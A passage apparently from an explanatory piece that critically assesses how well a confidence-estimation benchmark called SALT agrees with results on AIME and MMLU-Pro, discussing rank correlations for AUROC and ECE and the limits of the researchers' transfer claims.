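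Those correlations concern accuracy. The researchers also compared whether the confidence methods that work best on SALT work best elsewhere. SALT's results for lines agreed fairly well with results on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, with rank correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with MMLU-Pro was weak, and all the correlations depended heavily on how the researchers had rescaled the scores.

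The researchers conclude that SALT's findings transfer only under certain conditions. They suggest that agreement is weaker for single units because SALT detects differences that tests of whole answers miss. They may be right, but agreement would be just as weak if the single-unit findings applied only to SALT's tasks. The mismatch with MMLU-Pro is less surprising, because MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test and a confidence method that works for a single letter may not work for a long answer.
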